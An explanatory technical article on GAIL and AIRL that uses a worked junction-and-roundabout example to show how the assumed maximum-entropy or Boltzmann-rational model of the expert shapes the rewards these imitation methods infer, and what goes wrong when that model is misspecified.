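# The maximum-entropy model of the expert in GAIL and AIRL, and what happens to learned rewards when it is wrong

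## Demonstrations, rewards and the assumed expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, which gives each step of a task a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total. For many tasks the reward is hard to write, because people can drive or walk well without being able to write a formula for doing so. IRL starts from recordings of people doing the task and infers a reward that would explain what they did. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

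Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learn from such recordings by training a policy against a classifier that is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator, or expert, is the person or policy that produced the recordings, whether skilled or not. Both methods inherit an assumption about how the expert chooses actions, and the reward that AIRL returns depends on it. A problem small enough to solve by hand can show the assumption's effect.

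### A decision problem with two steps

A traveller at a junction can take one of two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Action B gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a roundabout with ten exits, each of which gives a reward of 0 and ends the trip.

The junction and the roundabout are states, meaning descriptions of the situation that contain everything relevant to what happens next. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action; here they involve no chance, since B always leads to the roundabout. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and the expert's policy is π_E. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the trajectory earns a return:

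r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 times the same reward now. States, actions, dynamics, a starting state, a discount and a reward make up a Markov decision process, the standard setting for all the methods discussed here.

The optimal long-run value Q_opt(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. At the junction, Q_opt is 1 for A and 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5 for B, so the best policy always takes A.

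In the inverse problem, we know everything in this description except the rewards. We have to infer them from a record of what the traveller chose at the junction and the roundabout.

### Why the choices alone do not answer it

A traveller who always takes A is consistent with the payments above. The same behaviour also fits a payment of 100 for A, or payments of zero everywhere, because then every action is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out this problem and called it degeneracy, meaning that any given policy is optimal under a large set of rewards.

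Some of this ambiguity has a precise form. Reward shaping adds to a reward the discounted difference of a number Φ(s), called a potential, attached to each state:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the roundabout has potential 2 and everything else has potential 0. Then the reward for B becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, and the reward at each exit becomes −2. The long-run value of B is still 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5, because the discounted −2 at the exit cancels the 1.8 that shaping added at the junction. Shaping leaves the best behaviour in that environment unchanged for every choice of Φ. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), the paper that introduced AIRL, restates an older result that no other class of reward changes has this property when the dynamics are unknown. It also points out that if the roads change, the best behaviour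 under a shaped reward can differ from the best behaviour under the original. For example, if B ended the trip at once but kept its shaped reward of 2.3, it would be better than A.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note another ambiguity, in which two rewards may assign the same values to everything the expert did but different values to states the expert never visited.

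People also behave inconsistently, which causes a different problem. If the traveller takes A on seven days and B on three, and we assume strict optimality, then A and B must be equally good, because an optimal agent never takes a worse action. We would infer the same tie if the traveller took B only once in a thousand days. On longer tasks, nearly every recording contains some mistake, so often no reward makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

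An IRL algorithm therefore needs a planner, a map from a reward function to a policy. The planner represents all of the agent's rationality and bias. Given a planner, the algorithm can look for the reward that would have produced the observed mix of choices, including mistakes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) count three planners in common use, one that assumes a strictly optimal expert and two that assume a noisy one. They add that the real relation between a person's preferences and actions is far more complicated than any of the three, so the assumed planner nearly always differs somewhat from the one that produced the demonstrations. This mismatch is called misspecification.

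A learned reward needs to capture the expert's motives correctly if someone wants to know what the expert was trying to achieve, or plans to optimise the reward in a new setting. If they only want a machine to copy the demonstrations, a reward that gets those motives wrong is acceptable as long as the copying works.

### Two noisy experts

The Boltzmann-rational model makes the probability of an action exponential in its optimal long-run value:

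π(a|s) = exp(Q_opt(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_opt(s,b)/α)

The sum runs over all actions b available in the state. The temperature α sets how random the modelled expert is. When α is near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action. As α grows, differences in value matter less and the expert's choice becomes closer to uniformly random. Skalse and Abate write the same model with a multiplier β, which is 1/α. Papers usually cite Ramachandran and Amir for this model. Their 2007 work on Bayesian IRL combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards.

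This expert slips now and then but plans as though it never will, since Q_opt supposes perfect play from the next step onward.

The maximum-causal-entropy model starts from a different objective. Its expert maximises expected reward plus α times the entropy of its own choices, now and later. Entropy, H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how spread out a choice is: it is zero when one action is certain and log n when n actions are equally likely. The word "causal" means that each choice depends only on what the expert knows when making it. A policy that maximises this objective is soft-optimal, and two equations that refer to each other define it:

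Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s,b)/α)

Here E is the expectation over the next state s′. The policy is then π(a|s) = exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))/α). At temperature α = 1, the difference Q_soft − V_soft, known as the soft advantage, equals log π(a|s).

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials comes from the entropy bonus. Suppose an agent at temperature 1 chooses among options with values x₁ to xₙ, picking probabilities to maximise average value plus entropy. The optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(xᵢ), and the maximum is log Σ exp(xᵢ). Kang (2026) proves this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and shows that the maximum is at least the value of the best option and exceeds it by at most log n.

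The two models predict different choices at the junction, even though their formulas for π look almost identical. At temperature 1, the Boltzmann-rational traveller values A at 1 and B at 0.5, and so picks B with probability e^0.5/(e^1 + e^0.5), or 38%. For the soft-optimal traveller, the ten worthless exits are worth log 10 = 2.30 in entropy. This raises the value of B to 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.30 = 2.57, against 1 for A, so the traveller picks B 83% of the time.

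The gap changes with temperature. The table gives the probability of B.

| Temperature | Boltzmann-rational expert | Soft-optimal expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 75% |
| 1 | 38% | 83% |
| 10 | 49% | 88% |

Both experts settle on A as the temperature falls, but only the soft-optimal one ever prefers B, which it does at any temperature above about 0.24. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a general difference between the models: a soft-optimal policy, unlike a Boltzmann-rational one, may give a worse action the higher probability. As the temperature rises, the soft-optimal expert's probability of choosing B at the junction approaches 89%. Rawat and Rust describe the limit as uniform choice, which is right only when every action leaves equally varied futures open.

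An analyst who picks the wrong one of these models infers the wrong reward. Suppose the traveller is soft-optimal and takes B 83% of the time, and the analyst knows that A has reward 1 and the exits have reward 0. If the analyst assumes the traveller is Boltzmann-rational, they infer a reward of about 2.6 for B, when the true reward is 0.5. A policy that maximises the inferred reward takes B, so its regret, the true reward lost by following it instead of the best policy, is 0.5 per trip. If instead the traveller is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst assumes they are soft-optimal, the inferred reward for B is about −1.6. The ten exits make B more attractive under the soft-optimal model, so only a low reward for B can explain why the traveller mostly avoided it.

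Doubling both the rewards and the temperature does not change the maximum-entropy policy, so a method can fix the temperature at 1 and rescale the rewards to match. This is harmless as long as the expert has the same temperature in every state.

### Where the model came from

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the maximum-entropy approach to IRL in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using location traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The traces covered twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving on a road network with over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average counts matched the drivers'. Many distributions meet this condition, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which requires the fewest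 assumptions beyond the data. When outcomes are deterministic, this distribution gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

At the junction, B does so well because ten of the eleven complete trips go through it and only one goes through A. The model does not lower the probability of the ten trips for being similar to one another. B gets 86% of the probability without discounting and 83% with a discount factor of 0.9.

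Ziebart and his co-authors considered this behaviour a virtue. In their example, there are three equally good routes, two of which share a first turn. The Boltzmann-rational model gives the separate route 50% and the others 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. They tested both models on held-out driving trips. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched slightly more of the distance driven, 78.8% against 77.3%. Its average log probability for a trip was −6.85 against −7.91, which makes the typical trip nearly three times as probable. The test could not show whether the learned road costs were the drivers' real ones, because nobody knew the real ones.

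The 2008 version handled chance only by assuming that it had little effect on behaviour. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. A road that led at random to one of ten places would earn a bonus even though the traveller did not choose the destination. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) removed the problem by counting only the entropy of the agent's own choices, and derived the equations for Q_soft and V_soft given above. Replacing the log-sum in those equations with an ordinary maximum gives the standard method for computing an optimal policy.

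They justified the maximum-causal-entropy model on the grounds that, among all models that match the expert's average counts, it has the smallest worst-case prediction error, as measured by log loss. Matching the counts also guarantees that the learner gets the same reward as the expert, whether the expert is good or poor, so long as the true reward is a weighted sum of those counts. Neither result requires the expert to value randomness. Treating the fitted weights as the expert's preferences requires the stronger assumption that the equations describe how the expert actually decides. A simulated helicopter experiment in the same paper gives that assumption some support. From five flawed attempts at hovering, the method learned a cost function whose best controller did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost. But the flaws were random noise added to an optimal controller,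 which is close to the kind of error the model assumes.

Econometricians call the same model dynamic discrete choice. In their version, each option carries a private shock to its payoff, which the agent sees and the observer does not, and the agent always takes the best option, without randomising. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities are those of a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, and Kang proves that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two accounts. In the economists' account, the ten exits are worth 2.30 because that is the average value of the largest of ten shocks. Rawat and Rust find this account easier to believe, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. However, it requires the shocks to be independent across options and over time,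 which is unlikely if all ten exits lead to the same car park.

### What GAIL and AIRL produce

Both methods work within the maximum-causal-entropy framework, and both compare the learner with the expert through the places they go and the things they do there. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s | π)

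For the soft-optimal traveller it is 0.17 for A, 0.83 for B and about 0.075 for each exit. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on the fact that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert's policy. The discriminator is the classifier trained to tell expert behaviour from the learner's. It takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of which of the two produced them.

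GAIL produces a policy whose occupancy measure the discriminator can no longer distinguish from the expert's. AIRL produces a policy and also a reward function, which an engineer can inspect or use to train a new policy in a different environment.

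## How GAIL uses the maximum-entropy model

Early IRL algorithms ran two nested loops. The outer loop set a reward, and the inner loop solved a full reinforcement learning problem to find the policy for it. The outer loop then adjusted the reward to bring that policy closer to the expert's. This is slow, and someone who only wants a good imitation doesn't need the reward. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy this procedure leads to and found a way to train it directly.

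### The objective

Ho and Ermon write the problem in costs, where a cost is a negative reward: c(s,a) = −r(s,a). Their IRL step looks for the cost function that solves

maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min_π [E_π[c] − H(π)] − E_{π_E}[c]

Here E_π[c] is the expected discounted cost of following π, which equals Σ ρ_π(s,a) c(s,a). H(π) is the discounted sum of the policy's action entropies, and ψ is a penalty on cost functions.

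The minimum in the middle is the planner, which finds the soft-optimal policy at temperature 1 for a given cost. This is the only step where the derivation assumes anything about how the expert decides. Without ψ, the expression is at most −H(π_E), because the soft-optimal policy's expected cost minus entropy is no higher than the expert's. The two are equal only when the expert is soft-optimal for c. The maximisation therefore finds costs that would make a soft-optimal agent behave as the expert did.

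The penalty ψ guards against overfitting. If every state-action pair has its own cost, IRL can fit any finite set of recordings perfectly, including their accidental features. Ho and Ermon allow ψ to be any convex function, and the choice of ψ determines the imitation algorithm.

### What policy comes out

Suppose IRL returns a cost c̃, and reinforcement learning then finds the soft-optimal policy for c̃. Ho and Ermon prove that this policy is the one that minimises

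ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π)

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure and ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, is

ψ*(x) = max_c [Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c)]

The proof puts both problems into one function of an occupancy measure and a cost:

L(ρ,c) = Σ (ρ − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) − H(ρ)

IRL finds the c that maximises the minimum of L over ρ, while the new problem finds the ρ that minimises the maximum of L over c. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the valid occupancy measures form a convex set, so the order of minimisation and maximisation does not matter and the two solutions form a saddle point. Because entropy is strictly concave in ρ, the new problem's solution is the only occupancy measure that minimises L for the learned cost c̃, so reinforcement learning on c̃ must arrive at it.

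The cost function is now only an intermediate variable. ψ* measures the distance between learner and expert as the maximum, over all cost functions, of the learner's expected cost minus the expert's, minus the penalty on the cost function.

### From exact matching to a discriminator

If the regularizer ψ is constant, it penalizes every cost function equally. Wherever the learner's and expert's occupancy measures differ, an extreme enough cost makes the difference in their expected costs arbitrarily large. ψ* is therefore infinite unless the two measures are equal, so the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

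The entropy term is still in the objective, but it has no effect on the policy, because only one policy meets the constraint ρ_π = ρ_E. It does affect the cost. Ho and Ermon show that the costs are the Lagrange multipliers of this constraint, which means they make an entropy-seeking agent behave like the expert. Without the entropy term, a cost of zero everywhere would also solve the problem.

At the junction, the soft-optimal traveller chooses B 83% of the time and the Boltzmann-rational traveller chooses it 38% of the time. Exact matching copies either policy correctly, but the cost inferred from the Boltzmann-rational traveller would be wrong.

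Exact matching is impractical with real recordings because nearly every state-action pair in a large environment is missing from the data, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Apprenticeship learning, an older family of methods, corresponds to a ψ that allows only cost functions that are weighted sums of a few hand-picked features. The learner then has to match only the averages of those features, which is feasible in large environments. However, if the features leave out something that matters, the learner can match every average and still not act like the expert.

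GAIL's penalty allows any cost function that is negative everywhere:

ψ_GA(c) = E_{π_E}[g(c(s,a))], with g(x) = −x − log(1 − eˣ)

GAIL's penalty on the cost function is infinite unless the cost is negative for every state-action pair. For the expert's state-action pairs, the penalty is lowest at a cost of −log 2, about −0.69, and grows without limit as the cost approaches zero.

This odd-looking formula turns the search for a cost into the training of a classifier. For a single state-action pair, the quantity inside ψ* is

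(ρ_π − ρ_E)c − ρ_E g(c) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − e^c)

Now write the cost as c = log(1 − D), where D is a number between 0 and 1. Summed over all pairs, the expression becomes

E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] + E_{π_E}[log D(s,a)]

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier whose output D is the probability that the expert produced the pair. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so D and 1 − D change places in their formulas. Most later papers give the expert the label 1.) The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Putting that back gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is zero only when the two are equal. With an adjustable weight λ on the entropy, GAIL's objective is to minimise

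D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π)

### The algorithm and the 2016 experiments

Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward −log(1 − D), plus the entropy bonus if λ is above zero.

The policy update is a single small step that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The algorithm therefore avoids the compute-intensive inner loop of fully solving a reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward.

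Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to getting a humanoid to run using 17 controls. The experts were policies they had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true cost, so no expert was short-sighted or biased. They compared GAIL with two apprenticeship learning methods and with behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state.

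GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it scored 4,516, against 4,463 for the expert and −494 for behavioural cloning. On the humanoid, it scored 10,201 with 80 demonstrations, against 9,575 for the expert, while behavioural cloning scored 5,661 with 240. Matching feature averages worked about as well as GAIL on cartpole and mountain car, two small classic tasks, but both apprenticeship methods did worse than random actions on Ant, a four-legged robot.

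GAIL achieved these results with few demonstrations, but it needed a lot of interaction with the environment. The humanoid policy trained on 75 million of its own state-action pairs, and Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much interaction as training the experts from the true cost.

### The entropy weight in practice

GAIL's derivation begins with an entropy weight, λ, of 1, but the experiments set λ to zero on eight of the nine tasks. With λ at zero, the objective is just the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which does not depend on the maximum-causal-entropy model.

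The exception was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. Ho and Ermon tried λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 there because behavioural cloning was beating GAIL. With four demonstrations, GAIL's score rose from −67 at λ = 0 to −32 at λ = 0.001. The gain was statistically significant, but behavioural cloning scored −11 and the expert −4. With eleven demonstrations, λ = 0 did slightly better than either positive value. A small entropy bonus seems to have helped the search for a good policy when data were scarce. The gain is not evidence that the expert valued randomness, since the expert came from the same kind of training as the experts on the other tasks.

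A large entropy weight λ makes the learner match the expert less closely. Suppose an expert makes a single choice between two actions and picks the first 90% of the time. Minimising GAIL's objective gives a learner that picks the first action only 65% of the time at λ = 1, and 89.96% of the time at λ = 0.001. GAIL's penalty for mismatch is finite, so minimising the objective can trade some mismatch for more entropy. If exact matching were required, the entropy term could not change the policy.

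Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, prove a general version of this. They model training as a system of differential equations and show that the ideal end state, in which the learner equals the expert and D is 1/2 everywhere, is not an equilibrium when λ is positive, so even a learner placed there would drift away. Setting λ to zero restores the equilibrium, but they keep the entropy term because it encourages exploration and limits overfitting. They instead add a penalty that pulls the discriminator's output towards 1/2. On Ant, this raised the average score from 2,087 to 2,411, while the expert scored 2,408. The convergence proof covers only a one-step version of the problem, and the practical algorithm leaves out the half of the correction that would require knowing the expert's policy.

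The entropy term also has a statistical justification. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that penalises both large rewards and departures from a reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform, the second penalty amounts to an entropy bonus. They prove that the error, measured as the gap in the penalised objective, shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes about twice as much of both. For plain imitation of an expert who acts at random, known lower bounds mean that halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations. The two results do not conflict, because the penalised objective has a somewhat different solution from plain imitation. The policy part of the bound also grows as the entropy weight λ shrinks, so the bound gives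 no guarantee at λ = 0.

Their proof places no condition on how the expert chooses actions. They use entropy to help the learner explore and learn from limited data, rather than to model the expert.

### Imitation without a rational expert

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the learner matches the expert, however the expert behaves. If the traveller takes B on 83% of trips out of habit, or because of a mistaken belief about the exits, a perfect GAIL learner also takes B on 83% of trips. Its average reward is 0.585 per trip, the same as the traveller's, when always taking A would earn 1. If several demonstrators differ in skill, GAIL copies the mixture of their behaviour.

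For some purposes, the user wants a policy that copies human behaviour, flaws included. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained GAIL on recordings of highway traffic to produce simulated drivers for testing autonomous vehicles. The simulated drivers had to be realistic because ideal drivers would make a poor test. Nobody knows the cost function that human drivers minimise, but GAIL can be trained without it.

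GAIL still assumes that the recorded state contains whatever the expert was responding to. Two drivers with different styles may act differently in the same recorded state, and a policy that sees only that state can at best reproduce their average. Bhattacharyya et al. added a hidden variable for driving style to address this. In another variant, they added domain knowledge about driving to the reward signal, which improves the policy's behaviour but means it is no longer purely imitating the expert.

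### Why the discriminator is not a reward

During training, the learner's reward is −log(1 − D). With the best possible discriminator, this equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), which depends on the learner as much as on the expert, so the final discriminator can't be treated as a record of what the expert wanted. The table shows the rewards at the junction when the expert takes B on 83% of trips.

| Learner's share of B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
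|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 83% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 1.48 | 0.63 |

Training on these rewards moves the learner towards 83% from either side. Once it gets there, both actions earn the same reward, as they would if the learner had matched any other expert. Fu and colleagues called GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. In AIRL, they built a reward function into the discriminator's formula.

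A constant reward can also do harm by favoring longer trips. Suppose an engineer trains a new policy at the junction on the final discriminator, and the program stops adding reward when the trip ends. Action A then earns 0.69, while B earns 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.69 = 1.32 because it takes two steps, so the new policy always takes B. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the same effect in standard benchmarks. GAIL's reward is always positive, so it acts as a bonus for staying alive. On tasks where survival is most of the problem, a policy can do well even if the discriminator has learned little, so good performance is weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

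Real discriminators never become perfectly constant, but the rewards they still give can be misleading. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) saved GAIL's discriminators throughout training on HalfCheetah and used them to score data from a separate policy as it improved from beginner to expert on the true reward. The late discriminators gave higher rewards to the poor early behaviour than to the good later behaviour. Luo, Cao and Yu attribute this to forgetting, because by the end of training the discriminator has long stopped seeing clumsy behaviour and can no longer tell it from the expert's. They also changed the gravity, trained new policies on the final discriminator, and counted how often an update moved the learned reward and the true reward in the same direction. This happened in between 60% and 70% of updates on three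 tasks and in 26% on Ant.

A discriminator can still give useful hints about the expert's reward. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the table-top game Klask, GAIL trained stably but played badly. Probes of the discriminator showed that its output tracked the distance between the player's peg and the ball, which was also a term in the expert's reward. *KlaskTron-IL* suggests using such probes to help design a reward by hand. An engineer would still have to decide which cues reflect a goal, because the discriminator responds to anything that separates expert from learner, such as the size of their movements.

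Recent work treats the reward formula purely as a means of training the policy. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) split each method into an estimate of the log ratio ℓ = log(ρ_E/ρ_π) and a formula that turns ℓ into a reward. They had a language model propose 200 formulas and kept those whose trained policies came closest to the expert's behaviour on a small Space Invaders game. The table compares the rewards given by the winner, DAIL, with those given by GAIL, AIRL and another variant called FAIRL. It covers three cases, in which the learner visits a pair 7.4 times as often as the expert (ℓ = −2), both visit it equally often (ℓ = 0), and the expert visits it 7.4 times as often as the learner (ℓ = 2).

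| Method | Reward formula | ℓ = −2 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | ℓ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| FAIRL | −ℓe^ℓ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |
| DAIL | ½ sigmoid(ℓ)(tanh(ℓ) + 1) | 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

On the game used for the search, DAIL came 20% closer to the expert's behaviour than GAIL and scored 12.5% higher. It also beat GAIL on average across other games and simulated robots. Chirra and his co-authors attribute this partly to the left-hand column, where GAIL still rewards behaviour typical of a nearly random policy and DAIL gives it almost no reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes a problem on the right-hand side too, where GAIL's reward rises sharply as D approaches 1 and destabilises training, and describes a fix that clips the extreme values. All these formulas are meant for training an imitator. They differ even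 in whether they give a positive reward to a pair that the expert strongly favours, and at ℓ = 0 each of them gives every pair the same value.

One recent method does assume a soft-optimal expert. Ho and Ermon had expected GAIL to learn much faster when started from a behaviourally cloned policy, but later experiments found little benefit, because the policy got worse as soon as adversarial training began. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the reward, which still starts out random and so makes an already good policy worse. To get a better initial reward, they assume that the expert is soft-optimal, which makes log π_E(a|s) a shaped version of the true reward, and they estimate it from the cloned policy. They use this reward only as a starting point, and its contribution to their error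 bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training rounds. If the expert is not soft-optimal, the method may lose some of the benefit of pretraining, but it still aims for the same policy.

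## How AIRL reads a reward from the expert's choices

GAIL's final discriminator gives every action the same score, because by then the learner's behaviour is indistinguishable from the expert's. AIRL puts the learner's action probabilities into the discriminator's formula, so the part learned in training describes only the expert. The design comes from work on fitting the maximum-entropy model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

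### From maximum likelihood to a discriminator

Take an environment without chance, and let R_θ(τ) be the total reward of a trajectory τ under a reward function with adjustable parameters θ. The maximum-entropy model gives the trajectory the probability

p_θ(τ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ_τ exp(R_θ(τ))

The average log probability of the recordings has the gradient

E_expert[∇R_θ(τ)] − E_{p_θ}[∇R_θ(τ)]

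Each update raises the reward of the expert's trajectories and lowers the reward of the trajectories the model predicts. The second part is hard to compute because it depends on Z, a sum over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning, an earlier method, estimates this part from samples. It draws trajectories from a policy that produces τ with probability q(τ), and weights each one by exp(R_θ(τ))/q(τ) to correct for the difference between q and p_θ. The estimate is most reliable when q is close to p_θ, so the method keeps retraining the policy to maximise reward plus entropy.

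Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that this procedure is a form of adversarial training. The best possible discriminator between expert and learner is p/(p + q), where p(τ) is the expert's probability of producing τ. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. But a program can compute q for its own policy, so they wrote q into the formula and left only p to learn, in its maximum-entropy form:

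D(τ) = (exp(R_θ(τ))/Z) / (exp(R_θ(τ))/Z + q(τ))

They treated Z as one more trainable number and proved that the classification loss is lowest when Z equals the weighted-sample estimate from guided cost learning. At that value, an update that improves the discriminator also increases the likelihood of the recordings. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals R_θ(τ) − log q(τ) − log Z, so it maximises reward plus entropy as before. Training the classifier fits the maximum-entropy model of the expert because the discriminator uses exp(R_θ)/Z in place of p.

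### From trajectories to single steps

Fu and colleagues implemented this method, which they call GAN-GCL, and found that it learned poorly. On HalfCheetah it scored −671, when random actions scored −988 and the expert 1,811. They blame the use of whole trajectories, which gives noisy estimates and lets the discriminator overfit. AIRL classifies single steps instead:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

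Here f is the learned function and π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of the action. The policy again trains on the discriminator's log-odds, and the denominators cancel:

log D − log(1 − D) = log exp(f(s,a)) − log π(a|s) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's own choices is the entropy of those choices. Training the policy therefore optimizes the maximum-causal-entropy objective at temperature 1, with f as the reward.

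AIRL takes a shortcut from trajectories to single steps. The log-odds of a whole trajectory are the sum of f − log π over its steps, plus a constant, and AIRL keeps one term of that sum. Kang points out that this differs from deriving the best classifier for a single step, which would require accounting for all the histories that could lead to that step. Kang defends the shortcut by arguing that it gives the right objective for the policy and a discriminator gradient of the right form. Gleave and Toyer prove that the gradient matches the maximum-likelihood gradient if the environment is deterministic and undiscounted and f is already the soft advantage of some reward. However, f isn't guaranteed to have this property during training, and people routinely use AIRL with a discount.

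The derivation has a second gap because it starts from a model of trajectories that differs from the model of an expert who plans with Q_soft and V_soft. Kang calls the trajectory model myopic because it adds up the scores of single steps, while a soft-optimal expert values an action by its reward plus the expected value of what follows. Suppose an expert chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 10 or −10 with equal probability. The trajectory model multiplies the chance of each outcome by the exponential of its reward, so winning the gamble has a weight of 0.5 × e¹⁰, or about 11,000, and the sure reward has a weight of 2.7. The model therefore predicts that the expert gambles more than 99.9% of the time and nearly always wins. A soft-optimal expert at temperature 1 compares the sure reward with the gamble's average reward of zero, and gambles 27% of the time.

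The two models agree when the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting. In other settings, the original derivation is a weak reason to interpret f as a reward. It is better to work out what f must be once training has finished.

### What f is at the end of training

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), the same as in GAIL. Setting AIRL's formula equal to this gives exp(f)/π = ρ_E/ρ_π. Each occupancy measure is π(a|s) times d(s), the discounted frequency of visits to the state, so the learner's action probability cancels:

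f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s))

When the learner has matched the expert, the last term is zero and f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

The policy then has no reason to change. With f = log π_E, its average training reward in a state is

Σ_a π(a|s) [log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s)]

This is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to π_E, which is zero when the two policies are equal and negative otherwise. The proof uses only the expert's action probabilities, so the result holds for any expert who gives every available action some probability, whether that expert plans well, plans badly or acts out of habit.

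The table shows f for the two noisy travellers at temperature 1, with the same true rewards as before.

| Traveller | f for A | f for B | f for each exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | −1.76 | −0.19 | −2.30 |
| Boltzmann-rational | −0.47 | −0.97 | −2.30 |

Every trip starts at the junction, so the values for A and B don't depend on what the learner does there. GAIL's rewards for these actions changed with the learner's policy.

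We need the maximum-causal-entropy model to get from f to a true reward. AIRL returns log π_E, the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, whether the expert is soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational. For a soft-optimal expert, log π_E is the soft advantage of the reward the expert was maximising, but for the Boltzmann-rational traveller it is the ordinary value Q_opt minus a number that depends only on the state, which is not the soft advantage of the true reward.

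Kang notes that even this soft advantage contains no information beyond the expert's choice probabilities, which economists estimate without adversarial training. Behavioural cloning also estimates these probabilities.

### A reward that fits every expert

One might hope that a biased expert would give itself away, because no reward could make its behaviour soft-optimal. An unrestricted reward always can. Set r(s,a) = log π(a|s) for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and suppose the soft value of every next state is zero. Then

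Q_soft(s,a) = log π(a|s) + γ × 0 = log π(a|s)

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp(log π(a|s)) = log Σ_a π(a|s) = log 1 = 0

The supposition satisfies the equations for Q_soft and V_soft, which have only one bounded solution, so it gives that solution. The soft-optimal policy is therefore exp(Q_soft − V_soft), which equals π.

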